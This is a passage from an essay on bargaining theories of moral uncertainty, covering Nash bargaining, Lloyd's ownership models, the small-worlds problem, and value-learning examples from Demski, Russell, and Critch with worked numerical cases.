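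Without a contract, each would block the shaft that she favours. The draw is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on Kagan's. If both promise to block neither shaft whoever wins, they get 16 and 8. Both gain, and this contract is the Nash solution. (The story has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving in that case, which would be worth 18 and 9 instead of 16 and 8. That would only make the contract more attractive.)

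For an indivisible choice, the tickets reproduce the random dictator point, so they also rarely lead to a definite compromise. If contracts may include further lotteries, maximizing the unweighted product means blocking neither shaft for certain only when the credence in Singer's view is between 48% and 52%. At 60%, the solution is to block neither shaft with probability 83% and otherwise to block the canaries' shaft.

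The lottery is harder to accept when one option is to kill someone. Suppose the agent in the trolley case has 10% credence in the theory on which she should push the man, George, to save two strangers, and 90% in the one that forbids it. One theory's representative wants to raise the probability of pushing and the other wants to lower it, so no contract helps both, and the agent is left with a 10% chance of killing George.

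Kaczmarek and colleagues expect critics such as Newberry and Ord to object that a random draw can't settle what an agent may do. If the 10% ticket won, the theory would tell her to kill a man even though she was 90% confident that doing so was seriously wrong. One of the three authors finds randomising plausible here, but another finds it "wildly unattractive".

### Taking the likeliest outcome

Their alternative keeps the tickets and contracts but drops the draw. The agent works out each option's chance of winning after the representatives have made their contracts, and chooses the option with the highest chance. She leaves George alone. In Mining Safari, she blocks neither shaft if her credence in Singer's view is anywhere from 24% to 76%, a much wider range than with a real draw. If several options tie, she may choose any of them.

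Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that this change is not arbitrary, because a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a concrete plan of action. The argument isn't very strong, since the agent could also follow a plan of rolling a ten-sided die and pushing George if it lands on one. The better reason for the change is probably that so many people find the lottery repugnant.

The change also has a drawback. When no contract is possible, the most likely outcome is the option with the most credence behind it, whether that credence is 51% or 99%. The diner who is 60% confident that meat is fine should therefore eat it, however wrong it is on the other view. A donor who awards a thousand identical grants one at a time would give all of them to the cause with 60% of her credence behind it. Proportionality was meant to avoid this result, which returns merely because she awards the grants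 separately.

Lloyd holds a separate lottery for each parcel. With a hundred parcels and a 60% credence, the favoured cause gets 60 on average and usually between 50 and 70. As the parcels become smaller and more numerous, the result approaches a proportional split. This links the two kinds of choice, but only if the lotteries are actually held.

In the diner's case, Plant dislikes both the lottery and letting the stronger view win, because both ignore the stakes. He prefers a trade over time, in which the diner gives up meat, which matters little on the permissive view, and in return later does more of what that view recommends, such as charity work if it is utilitarian. This trade requires one bargain to cover several choices, and Kaczmarek and colleagues would let it cover any plan the agent can decide on now.

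### Lloyd's property owners

Lloyd's earlier model, the Property Rights Theory, starts by comparing moral uncertainty to scarcity. A surgeon who has some credence in utilitarianism may feel torn about killing one patient to save five others with his organs. If she had an unlimited supply of organs, utilitarianism and its rivals would agree that she should not kill him. Societies often handle scarcity by giving people property and letting them trade, and Lloyd proposes doing the same for moral theories.

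Each theory's representative owns working time as well as money, so the representatives have more to exchange. Suppose Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. On one of her theories, the world most needs climate research by people like her, and on the other it most needs donations to global health. The first theory's representative can buy some of the second's working hours with money, including Kathleen's research wages. Kathleen then spends more of her working life on research than she would if she divided her time in proportion to her credences, and she gives all her money to global health.

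If research has to be a full-time career, the first representative may not have enough resources to secure all of those hours. Kathleen might then work full time as a software developer and divide her donations according to her credence in each hypothesis. Lloyd's model can recommend quite different lives depending on whether a career can be divided.

### Position Maximin

The representatives still need a rule for choosing among contracts that benefit them all. Lloyd tentatively adopts Position Maximin, which doesn't need vNM utilities because it uses only each theory's ranking of the outcomes.

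The agent first removes every outcome that is worse than the disagreement point on at least one theory, and every outcome that is not Pareto optimal. She then scores each remaining outcome on each theory by the fraction of remaining outcomes, including itself, that are no better on that theory. She picks the outcome whose lowest score is highest.

Lloyd's example has three theories and three outcomes, X, Y and Z, all of which are better than the disagreement point on every theory.

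| Theory | Ranking | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X, Y, Z | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | Z, Y, X | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Third | Y, X, Z | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Lowest fraction | | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Y wins because no theory ranks it last. Lloyd also describes the rule as a procedure. Each representative first lists her favourite outcome, then adds her second choice, and so on until some outcome is on every list. Here Y is on all three lists once each contains two outcomes.

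When the outcomes form a continuous range, the fractions are measured by length. In Procreation at equal credence, the Pareto optimal outcomes that leave neither theory below 0 are those that give up to 23% of the money to either fertility or contraception and the rest to nets. The middle of this range gives everything to nets, as the Nash solution does. At 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the range runs from 8% for contraception to 38% for fertility, and its middle gives 15% to fertility. The result doesn't change if Jane lists utilitarianism twice, because an identical copy has the same fractions and so doesn't change the lowest one. Position Maximin therefore handles duplicate theories better than the unweighted Nash product does.

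But duplicating an outcome does change the result. Suppose Z is a donation to a charity, and the agent lists it three times because she could pay from any of three bank accounts. Five outcomes are now left. On the second theory, Y is at least as good as only two of them, itself and X, so its lowest fraction falls to 2/5. Each version of Z is at least as good as all three versions on every theory, so its lowest fraction is 3/5, and Z wins. The agent's choice of charity would then depend on how many bank accounts she has.

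She could merge outcomes that are equally good on every theory, but outcomes that differ trivially would cause the same problem. In the continuous case, Lloyd has to assume that each resource has a natural measure, such as hours rather than hours squared for time. The Nash solution avoids these problems because it uses the sizes of the gains, which is also why it needs vNM utilities. An agent with some credence in a theory without such utilities may have to accept one difficulty or the other.

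### Assuming the shares

The most serious criticism of both ownership models is that they assume what they should prove. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credences are weights in the product, and a proportional split follows only in some cases. In a marketplace, the agent hands out proportional shares before any bargaining begins. Jane then predictably divides her money in proportion to her credences, so the result can't count as independent support for doing so.

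Clone independence supports giving each theory a share of the resources equal to its credence. It requires that splitting a theory into identical copies leave their total share unchanged. If a theory's share depends only on its credence, a theory at 60% must therefore get as much as two copies at 30% each, or twenty at 3%. Since the shares must also add up to the whole, they must equal the credences. This is a better argument than saying that 80% of the resources is a more natural use of an 80% credence than 80% of the "bargaining power". It explains why shares should be proportional if theories own resources, but not why an agent should treat theories as owners.

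Owning a share of the money also entitles a representative to spend it on things the others consider harmful. Suppose Jane has 5% credence in a view on which she should fund something that is terrible on every other view she takes seriously. The representative of that view owns 5% of the money and may spend it on that. In an online discussion of his paper, Lloyd answered this kind of worry with the Coase theorem, an economic result about people who can bargain freely. The other representatives can offer to pay the 5% representative not to cause the harm, so causing it would cost her that payment.

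A reader objected that this makes the victims pay. They may not have enough to offer, and some representatives may have no harmless second choice that they could be paid to pursue. The arrangement also rewards extortion, because a representative who barely cares about a harmful project could threaten to fund it just to be paid not to. These objections seem right. Real markets work tolerably well partly because the law forbids some uses of property. A moral marketplace would need similar limits, but the theories disagree about which uses are harmful, and the agent doesn't know which theory is right.

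## Deciding how many choices go into one bargain

A bargain that covers several choices gives the hypotheses more to trade, as when Plant's diner gives up meat now and does more charity work later. But the agent has to decide which choices to include, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that her decision can change what she should do today. In their 2019 draft, this problem was one of two points on which they judged MEC superior to bargaining.

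### Jenny's two choices

Their example is Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die. She also has $1 million to give away, and can spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction or on supporting homeless people. Neither choice affects the other. Jenny has 50% credence in each of two theories, total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and funding extinction-risk reduction is much better than helping the homeless. Under the common-sense theory, killing is much worse than letting die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than funding extinction-risk reduction.

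If Jenny takes the choices separately, she faces two bargains, each with two opposed options, so she should toss a fair coin for each. If she puts them into one bargain, she compares four plans. The lowest utility on each theory is −10, so she measures gains from (−10, −10).

| Plan | Utilitarian | Common-sense | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk reduction | 10 | −10 | (20, 0) | 0 |
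| Let two die, fund extinction-risk reduction | 9 | 9 | (19, 19) | 361 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 | (0, 20) | 0 |

At equal credence, the exponents only replace each product with its square root, which doesn't change the ranking. No lottery does better than the top-ranked option, so Jenny should let the two die and fund extinction-risk reduction. She should do the same at any credence in utilitarianism from 5% to 95%.

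Greaves reaches the same plan from the random dictator point, which is (0, 0) here. The gains are then (9, 9), with a product of 81. Killing one and supporting the homeless also has a product of 81, but the discarding step removes it. The range of credences that support the compromise shrinks to about 20–80%.

The two coin tosses make all four plans equally likely, so their average value is 0 on each theory, 9 points below the joint plan. There is a one in four chance that Jenny will kill someone and then give the money to the homeless, which is worth −9 on both theories. Bargaining over one choice at a time has a defect similar to one that Gustafsson describes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that the rule he once defended can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series on every theory the agent finds credible, and he extends the argument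 to several other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

### Stakes within a theory

On the utilitarian theory, the donation is worth 19 points and the choice about killing is worth 1. On the common-sense theory, these figures are reversed. The joint plan follows each theory on the choice where it has more at stake, so both do better than they would if Jenny tossed two coins. The utilitarian theory loses half a point because Jenny now never kills the one, and gains 9.5 points because the money now always goes to extinction-risk reduction. The common-sense theory loses half a point on the donation and gains 9.5 on the choice about killing.

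This calculation uses only the ratio of 19 to 1 within each theory, and no common unit between theories. The bargain therefore depends on how much a choice matters on a theory compared with other choices on that theory, so a theory on which every choice matters a great deal gets no extra influence.

Whether Nash bargaining selects the compromise also depends on how lopsided the stakes are. If each theory has r times as much at stake on its main issue as on the other, and the disagreement point d is the anti-utopia point, the compromise is selected for credences between 1/(r + 1) and r/(r + 1). That range is 25% to 75% when the ratio is 3 to 1, and only 50% when the ratio is 1 to 1.

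When dinner is the only choice in the bargain, the diner should eat meat with probability 60%. Suppose she adds a decision about charity work, which matters much more than dinner on her permissive view and much less on the strict one. If the ratios are like Jenny's, she should do the charity work and eat no meat. This result is more attractive, but she reaches it only by considering charity work when she chooses dinner.

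### The problem of small worlds

Decision theorists call a model of one limited choice a small world and a model that covers more of the agent's life a grander one. The grandest would cover every choice she will ever face, which is too much for anyone to work with. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt infer that a usable rule must give roughly the same advice in small models as in grand ones. Since no small model is uniquely correct, the advice should also hold up across many ways of dividing up her choices, but the Nash solution's advice does not.

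Two choices may not be enough, because adding a third can change the bargain a lot. Suppose Jenny also has the casting vote on a treaty that would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. Passing it is worth 400 points on the utilitarian theory. It is worth −1 point on the common-sense theory, because she promised a colleague she would vote against it.

| Choices in one bargain | Killing | Donation | Treaty |
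|---|---|---|---|
| None, each taken alone | Coin toss | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| The first two | Let two die | Extinction risk | Coin toss |
| All three | Let two die | Homeless people | Vote for it |

When all three choices go into one bargain, letting the two die, funding extinction-risk reduction and passing the treaty has gains of (419, 19) over the anti-utopia point, for a product of 7,961. Giving the money to the homeless instead, with the other two choices unchanged, has gains of (400, 20) and a larger product of 8,000, so the bargain selects that plan. Using the random dictator point leads to the same plan. The donation's value under each theory has not changed. But once the treaty has brought the utilitarian gain to 400, funding extinction-risk reduction would add only 19 points to it, an increase of less than 5%, while reducing the common-sense gain by exactly 5%.

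The larger bargain is better on both theories. If Jenny settled the first two choices together and tossed a coin for the treaty, the gains would average (219, 19.5), compared with (400, 20) when she considers all three. So she has good reason to look further ahead if she can. But a choice she has not yet thought of might reverse what she should do with the money today.

Plant replies that planning a life is complicated even for someone certain about morality, and that this is no reason to adopt simplistic rules. That is true, but it understates the difference bargaining makes. If Jenny were certain of utilitarianism, she could decide on the donation without considering the treaty, because the two choices are independent, but when she bargains, ignoring the treaty can lead her to the wrong donation.

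### Why MEC can take choices one at a time

MEC adds credence-weighted values, so it can treat independent choices separately. If the figures in Jenny's table share a unit, funding extinction-risk reduction beats supporting the homeless by 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9 points, and letting two die beats killing one by the same margin. Both verdicts hold whether she considers the choices together or separately, and the treaty doesn't change them. The Nash solution adds logarithms of total gains. Because the logarithm of a total is not the sum of the logarithms of its parts, its verdicts can depend on which choices are bargained over together.

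Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the condition that every theory must treat the issues as separable. If the person Jenny might kill were the only scientist able to spend the million well, the value of the donation would depend on whether she killed him. MEC would then also have to consider the two choices together.

MEC's advantage also requires that the exchange rate between the theories not depend on which choices are in the model. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out in a note that MEC has its own small-worlds problem when it normalises the theories to a common scale. Suppose Jenny stretches each theory's utilities to run from 0 to 1. At equal credence, each of her first two choices is a tie alone, but together they favour the compromise. Once the treaty is included, the donation is worth 19/420 of the utilitarian range and 1/21 of the common-sense range. The second fraction is slightly larger,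 so the money goes to the homeless, as it does in the bargain. Only versions of MEC with a fixed exchange rate therefore keep the advantage, and a main reason for bargaining was the hope of doing without one.

### Bargaining over the plans one can decide on now

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call any stopping point short of the grandest model arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree and propose "decisionism", which they take from Brian Hedden's work on what counts as an option. A rule for moral uncertainty is meant to help an agent make a decision, so her options should be the plans she can decide on at that moment. Jenny should therefore bargain over all four of her plans and choose the compromise, since almost anyone can decide on one of those, though almost nobody can decide now on a plan for the rest of her life that covers every contingency.

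This is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness, though Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what counts as being able to decide on a plan. The verdicts are still unstable. If two women had Jenny's credences and faced all three of her choices, but one could keep only two choices in mind and the other could manage three, then under Decisionism the first should fund extinction-risk reduction and the second should help the homeless. The verdict for the first woman might change if she slept well or used a spreadsheet. It seems odd for the right use of a million dollars to depend on this, even if an agent with less foresight has some excuse for choosing differently.

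Decisionism also needs something to keep the agent to her plan. Suppose Jenny faces the choice about killing today and the choice about the donation tomorrow. Today she lets the two die, as the plan requires. Tomorrow only the donation is left to decide, and a fresh bargain over its two opposed options results in a coin toss. The two days together are then worth −0.5 on the utilitarian theory and 9.5 on the common-sense theory. Tossing a coin for both choices would have been better on the utilitarian theory, at 0.

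### Contracts over future choices

Lloyd deals with this by letting the theories' representatives make contracts about choices the agent has yet to face. In his example, an agent has equal credence in two theories. She must spend 100 units of a resource now on D or E, and will have another 100 later to spend on E or F.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per unit on theory 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
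| Value per unit on theory 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Without a contract, each representative spends her half in each period on whichever option her theory ranks higher. The agent buys 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which is worth 500 + 200 + 50 = 750 on each theory. With a contract, theory 2's representative spends her first 50 units on D, and in return theory 1's representative spends her later 50 on F. The agent then buys 100 units of D and 100 of F, which is worth 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 on each theory. Lloyd's Position Maximin rule and the Nash solution both select this contract.

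To make the contract last, Lloyd has the agent model the whole series of choices she has faced so far whenever she makes a decision. Jenny's choice about killing therefore stays in the bargain when she comes to the donation, and she no longer tosses a coin for the money. Lloyd adds that she should make the agreed donation even if she broke the plan on the first day and killed the one person. He argues that the other side still got what it bargained for, because it determined what was appropriate. But a theory that cares whether the person lives gains little from that.

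Lloyd says his model avoids the small-worlds problem because of its broader scope. In principle it does, since the contracts can cover every future choice. But he assumes the agent knows these are the last two choices of her life, and acknowledges that otherwise the contracts would have to cover later choices too. Suppose there is a third period, with 100 units to spend on X or Y. Each unit of X is worth 80 on theory 1 and nothing on theory 2, and each unit of Y is worth 1 on theory 2 and nothing on theory 1. Position Maximin now gives D only about 47 of the first 100 units, and the Nash solution gives it none, because theory 1's representative accepts less in the first period in exchange for influence in the third. How the agent spends her money today therefore depends on whether she plans for two periods or three.

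Uncertainty about future choices causes another difficulty. In a second example of Lloyd's, the agent has 100 units now and a 20% chance of another 100 later. One representative gives up her share of the present spending in exchange for about 75 of the later units, if they come, going to the good her theory prefers. This raises her theory's expected utility from 0 to 35.7. But if the money does come, Lloyd thinks the agent should redo the bargain as if she had always known it would, so that she doesn't act on out-of-date evidence. The preferred good then gets only 55 units. A contract specifying 55 units would have been worth −32.9 to the representative's theory, so the representative would have refused it. She signs the original contract only because Lloyd stipulates that the representatives expect all contracts to be enforced.

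### Using the weights from a rough lifetime bargain

Lloyd suggests that agents could use a simpler procedure that roughly approximates his model, and leaves the details to future research. For the Nash solution, one way to do this is to use the implied weights. In the bargain that includes the treaty, the utilitarian gain is 400 and the common-sense gain is 20, so one common-sense point counts as much as 20 utilitarian points. With this exchange rate, Jenny can take her choices one at a time and still reach the joint plan. Giving the money to the homeless wins by 20 to 19, the treaty by 400 to 20, and letting the two die by 380 to 1.

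She could therefore make one rough estimate of how much each hypothesis stands to gain over her lifetime, and use the resulting weights from day to day. An unforeseen choice that adds 1% to a hypothesis's total gain lowers its weight by only about 1%, so most surprises would hardly matter. A surprise as large as the treaty would still matter, and even a small one could change a close decision like the donation. Between surprises she would in effect be following MEC, with an exchange rate based on her guess about the rest of her life.

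## Bargaining when evidence about the right values is still to come

An agent that is uncertain about its values may be able to learn more about them before it acts. In 2023, quetzal_rainbow, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked about an agent that is 60% sure it values paperclips and 40% sure it values human flourishing. Such an agent should not pursue only paperclips, but should still try to learn which of the two it values.

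A Nash bargain meets the first requirement if the agent can divide its resources. Suppose the agent has 100 units to spend, each hypothesis counts the units spent on its own goal, and the disagreement point d is (0, 0). The agent can then spend 60 units on paperclips and 40 on flourishing. If it can't divide the units, it must use a lottery with a 60% chance of spending them all on paperclips and a 40% chance of spending them all on flourishing, which hardly avoids staking everything on one goal.

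The second requirement is harder to meet. Suppose a test would reveal the right hypothesis, and the agent would then spend everything on the right goal. If paperclips count under the paperclip hypothesis whether or not it turns out to be right, the test is worth 60 on that hypothesis, because there is a 60% chance that all 100 units will go to paperclips. Similarly, the test is worth 40 on the flourishing hypothesis. The agent can get (60, 40) without the test, so it has no reason to give up even one unit for it. But if outcomes count under each hypothesis only when that hypothesis is right, the test is worth 100 on both, and taking it is better on both as long as it uses fewer than 40 units.

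### Fixing a policy in advance

Abram Demski's essay *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) examines this problem for machines that have to learn what people value. UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. As LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains, updateful theories change the probabilities they use as evidence comes in, while UDT always maximises expected utility by its original probabilities, called its prior. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose a policy, which specifies an action for every observation it might make, and then follows that policy. The best policy often specifies different actions for different evidence, so the agent can behave as if it had learned something without revising its prior.

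Demski asks whether this also works for learning about values. He imagines that the designers of a superintelligent machine have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, and give each 50% credence. The machine can tell within three seconds of starting up whether it is in rainbow-world, where people value rainbows, or puppy-world, where they value puppies. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 on the rainbow hypothesis, but filling it with puppies is worth only 90 on the puppy hypothesis, because puppies are harder to make.

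The machine has four policies to choose from. In the table, the value on the rainbow hypothesis comes first in each pair.

| Policy | Each counts its own world | Expected utility | Each counts both worlds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | (100, 0) | 50 | (200, 0) | 100 |
| Always make puppies | (0, 90) | 45 | (0, 180) | 90 |
| Learn, then make what people value | (100, 90) | 95 | (100, 90) | 95 |
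| Learn, then make the other thing | (0, 0) | 0 | (100, 90) | 95 |

If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world, learning has a much higher expected utility and the updateless machine does what its designers want. If the rainbow hypothesis also assigns value to rainbows made in puppy-world, and the puppy hypothesis likewise values puppies in either world, then always making rainbows has the highest expected utility, at 100 against 95. The machine would therefore make rainbows even after seeing overwhelming evidence that people value puppies.

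Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbours". A utility function can count events in a world that is not actual. For example, someone in puppy-world could run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and a utility function could count the puppies in the simulation. Anyone who cares about the patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical universe, even if no computer ever displays them, already has values of this kind. Human values may well be nosy, so Demski rejects the easy solution of giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero.

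### Learning as the disagreement point

His remedy is to have the hypotheses bargain over the machine's policy.

1. Find the policy that an updateful agent would follow, and use it as the disagreement point d. One such policy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acts on it.
2. For each hypothesis, calculate the expected utility of every policy on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and subtract its expected utility at d.
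3. Choose the policy with the largest product of these gains, if necessary with the prior credences as exponents.

If no evidence arrives, Thompson sampling gives the random dictator point. With evidence, the right hypothesis becomes more likely to be drawn, so its fallback is better. The bargain cannot leave any hypothesis below its fallback in d, so the expected utility for each is at least as high as it would be with a machine that simply learned and acted on what it learned.

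In the second case, learning puts d at (100, 90). All four policies lie on the line from (200, 0) to (0, 180), so learning is on the Pareto frontier, and any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for the other. Always making rainbows would give the puppy hypothesis 0, which is below its fallback of 90, so the discarding step removes that policy. Only the point (100, 90) is left, and the machine can stay with learning.

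But making the opposite of what people value is also worth (100, 90), and so is tossing a coin at the start to choose between making only rainbows and making only puppies. The product of gains is zero for all three policies, so the bargain does not distinguish between them. An agent could by convention keep its fallback when no deal improves on it, but a small change in the hypotheses also breaks the tie.

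Suppose that, under each hypothesis, what happens in the other world counts at 95% of full value. Learning is still worth (100, 90), but making the opposite of what people value is worth (95, 85.5), and the coin toss is worth (97.5, 87.75). Both are worse than learning under each hypothesis, so learning is the only solution. The same is true at any fraction below 100%. Without the bargain, the updateless machine would still make only rainbows at 95%, because that policy has an expected utility of 97.5. It would switch to learning only if the fraction fell below 90%.

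The change can also be described as a change of prior. When both worlds count equally, learning maximises expected utility only if the credence in the rainbow hypothesis is 9/19, or about 47%. At that credence all four policies tie. Above it the machine should always make rainbows, and below it always puppies. The small shift from the original prior of 50% to 47% is enough to keep the machine from ignoring one hypothesis completely.

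In Demski's example, bargaining does not improve on learning, because no trade would benefit both hypotheses. Suppose instead that each thing is easier to make in the world where people do not value it. In rainbow-world the machine can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 180, and in puppy-world it can make rainbows worth 200 or puppies worth 90. If both hypotheses still count both worlds equally, learning is worth (100, 90) as before, but making the opposite of what people value is worth (200, 180), which is the Nash solution. If people love rainbows, the machine would then fill their universe with puppies, and their compensation would be the rainbows it would have made if they had loved puppies. Anyone who finds this absurd probably doesn't think human values are this nosy.

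### The case for always making rainbows

A commenter on the essay argued that the updateless machine was right. If neither hypothesis distinguishes between the two worlds, the commenter reasoned, there is no point in finding out which one is actual, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources.

Demski replies that the answer depends on what the 50% figures mean. If they describe how much people value each thing, the machine should indeed make only rainbows. If they are credences about what people truly value, he thinks the machine should follow a policy it knows is better by those true values, even if another policy has higher expected utility. He compares this to frequentist statistics, which looks for guarantees that hold whatever the true value of an unknown quantity is.

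This reply is too strong. In the second case, always making rainbows is worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true, twice as much as learning, so learning is not better by people's true values "whatever they are". The bargain does guarantee that no hypothesis does worse than it would under ordinary learning. This protects people from getting nothing if they value puppies, but if they value rainbows, they get less than they would from always making rainbows. The commenter also pressed Demski on whether learning has any value if both hypotheses really are nosy, and Demski nearly conceded in an earlier draft of his answer that it does not.

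The commenter's argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a unit of rainbow utility is worth the same as a unit of puppy utility. If we rescaled the puppy hypothesis so that 90 became 110, always making puppies would beat always making rainbows by 110 to 100. An agent with no exchange rate between the hypotheses can't say which of these two policies is better, whereas the bargain gives the same answer on any scale.

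Another commenter suggested designing the machine to match the values it observes around it, instead of promoting them everywhere. In effect, each hypothesis would count only what happens in its own world. This would work well unless people's values are nosy, in which case it would misrepresent them.

### The value of moral information

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether it is worth spending resources to learn which moral theory is true. Plant listed this as an open question for his own bargaining approach. Lloyd's answer is to change what the theories' representatives believe.

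In his example, an agent has equal credence in two theories and 100 units to spend on goods X, Y and Z. On the first theory, a unit of X is worth 10, a unit of Y 9 and a unit of Z −10. On the second, Y is also worth 9, but the values of X and Z are swapped. Without further information, the representatives agree to spend everything on Y, which is worth 900 on each theory. Before spending the money, the agent can pay an infallible oracle to say which theory is true, which reduces the value of the outcome by w on either theory.

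Lloyd stipulates that each representative is certain of her own theory, so each expects the oracle to confirm it. That would give her control of all 100 units and a value of 1,000 − w. Both want to consult the oracle whenever w is below 100. MEC gives the same answer if the theories measure value in the same unit.

Suppose instead that the representatives share the agent's beliefs, as Lloyd thinks they implicitly do in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model. Each then expects consulting the oracle to bring a 50% chance of 1,000 and a 50% chance of −1,000, so it is worth −w to her. Both would turn the oracle down even if it were free, because buying Y is worth 900 to each of them.

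Giving the representatives beliefs that the agent knows can't all be true may seem unjustified. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, offers a better reason for much the same change. In his example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or exchange it for a coin toss that pays 96 on heads and nothing on tails. She has equal credence in standard expected utility theory, on which the toss is worth 48, and in a risk-averse theory that squares the probability of winning, on which it is worth 24. If she asks an oracle which theory is correct, she will follow its answer.

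| Option | Standard theory | Risk-averse theory | Average if each judges only the case where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 40 |

Both theories rank tossing the coin above asking the oracle, so any rule that follows the theories when they agree must rule out asking, however it weighs them when they disagree. Russell's solution ignores what a theory implies about cases in which it is false. If the standard theory is correct, asking the oracle leads Rita to toss the coin, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, she keeps the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, higher than the average for either of the other options.

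Lloyd's confident representatives have the same effect, as do Demski's hypotheses when they count only their own worlds. If d stays fixed, a Nash bargain between such hypotheses never gives the agent a reason to refuse a free and infallible oracle, because the oracle gives every hypothesis its best option in the only case that counts for it, the one where it is true. This seems the right way to set up a bargain if the agent wants to do what is actually right. But besides listing utilities for the options, the agent has to specify what each policy would lead to if each hypothesis were true.

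Russell also finds that always valuing moral information can conflict with valuing factual information. Rico, who is undecided between the same two kinds of theory, can take 23 for certain or accept a gamble. If the standard theory is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the payoff depends on two coin tosses: tails on the first pays 32, two heads pay 96, and heads followed by tails pays nothing. Before the first toss, the gamble is worth 22 on the risk-averse theory, so Rico should take the 23. But once he sees the first coin, the gamble is worth 24 on that theory after heads and 32 after tails. He would switch to the gamble either way, so by his present standards he should avoid looking at the coin.

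An agent can benefit from learning more clearly what each hypothesis values, as well as from learning which hypothesis is right. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. If neither places any value on the other's part, the Nash solution now gives each of them the full value of the orange instead of half.

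London and Mohseni prove that, in a symmetric bargain over a divisible good, both sides can expect to gain from this kind of reflection if they might turn out to value the good's parts differently. They assume that neither side expects reflection to make the original options look better or worse on average. Their explanation, that a party's Nash payoff never falls when the feasible set grows and d stays fixed, does not hold in general, because the Nash solution violates monotonicity. Outside their setting, a newly discovered option can help one hypothesis at the expense of another, though searching for new options may still be worthwhile.

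### Bets on the evidence

Hypotheses that expect different evidence can also trade on that difference. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies this for two people who jointly build a machine and disagree about the facts as well as the goals. In the paper's example, a robot will decide how to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse.

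If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. But the robot could give Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Each is 90% confident of getting the cake, so each values this policy at 27. The policy is also the Nash solution when the disagreement point d is (0, 0).

A machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow this policy. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must give each party a starting weight and multiply it by the probability that the party assigned to the machine's observations. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each. After the robot sees red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores only 10. The party whose beliefs predicted the evidence better therefore gets more influence over the machine's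 goals as well as its forecasts.

The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that updates its credences. Critch points out that the machine acts as if some hidden fact determined both how the world works and which utility function is correct. There is no such fact in the case of Alice and Bob, because the colour of the cake is not evidence about whose desires are right. The assumption is much less artificial for an agent that is uncertain about its values. People who value rainbows will behave differently from people who value puppies, so their behaviour is evidence about what the machine should do.

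Critch's theorem therefore helps explain when a bargain leads an agent to learn. If each hypothesis counts only its own world, every policy is scored under the rainbow hypothesis as if the evidence will show that people value rainbows, and under the puppy hypothesis as if it will show that they value puppies. Learning from the evidence is then a bet with a expected win under both hypotheses. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change. This applies to Demski's second case, where counting both worlds equally has the same effect as believing them equally likely, so neither hypothesis can gain from a bet on the evidence.

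The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal, and Critch leaves the parties' fallbacks to later work. In a Nash bargain, maximizing the product of gains sets the starting weights, and Critch's rule then determines how they should change.

### Reopening the bargain

In Critch's model, the parties agree on a policy once and the machine follows it. Lloyd wants the agent to redo the bargain whenever her credences change, as if she had always had her present ones, because he thinks it wrong for the "dead hand" of her past credences to govern her. She does the same when she gets new evidence about the facts.

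His example with goods D, E and F illustrates the effect. Suppose the agent has bought 100 units of D under the contract, and her credence in the second theory then falls from 50% to 10% before she buys the promised 100 units of F. She asks what the representatives would have agreed if they had owned 90% and 10% of the resources from the start. Under Lloyd's Position Maximin rule, they would still have bought 100 units of D, but only about 51 of F. The second theory keeps some benefit from the trade but loses nearly half of what the original contract promised.

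This is attractive if the agent has largely given up a theory. It works less well when only the facts have changed. Suppose Jenny will face just one of her two choices, the donation or the choice about killing, and each is equally likely. Each theory still has 19 points at stake on one choice and 1 on the other. If she bargains before she knows which choice is coming, she will plan to fund extinction-risk reduction if it is the donation and to let the two die if it is the choice about killing. Measured from the worst outcome, this plan is worth 9.5 points on average on each theory. If she waits until she knows, or reopens the bargain then, she will face two opposed options and toss a coin, which is worth only 5 points on average on each theory.

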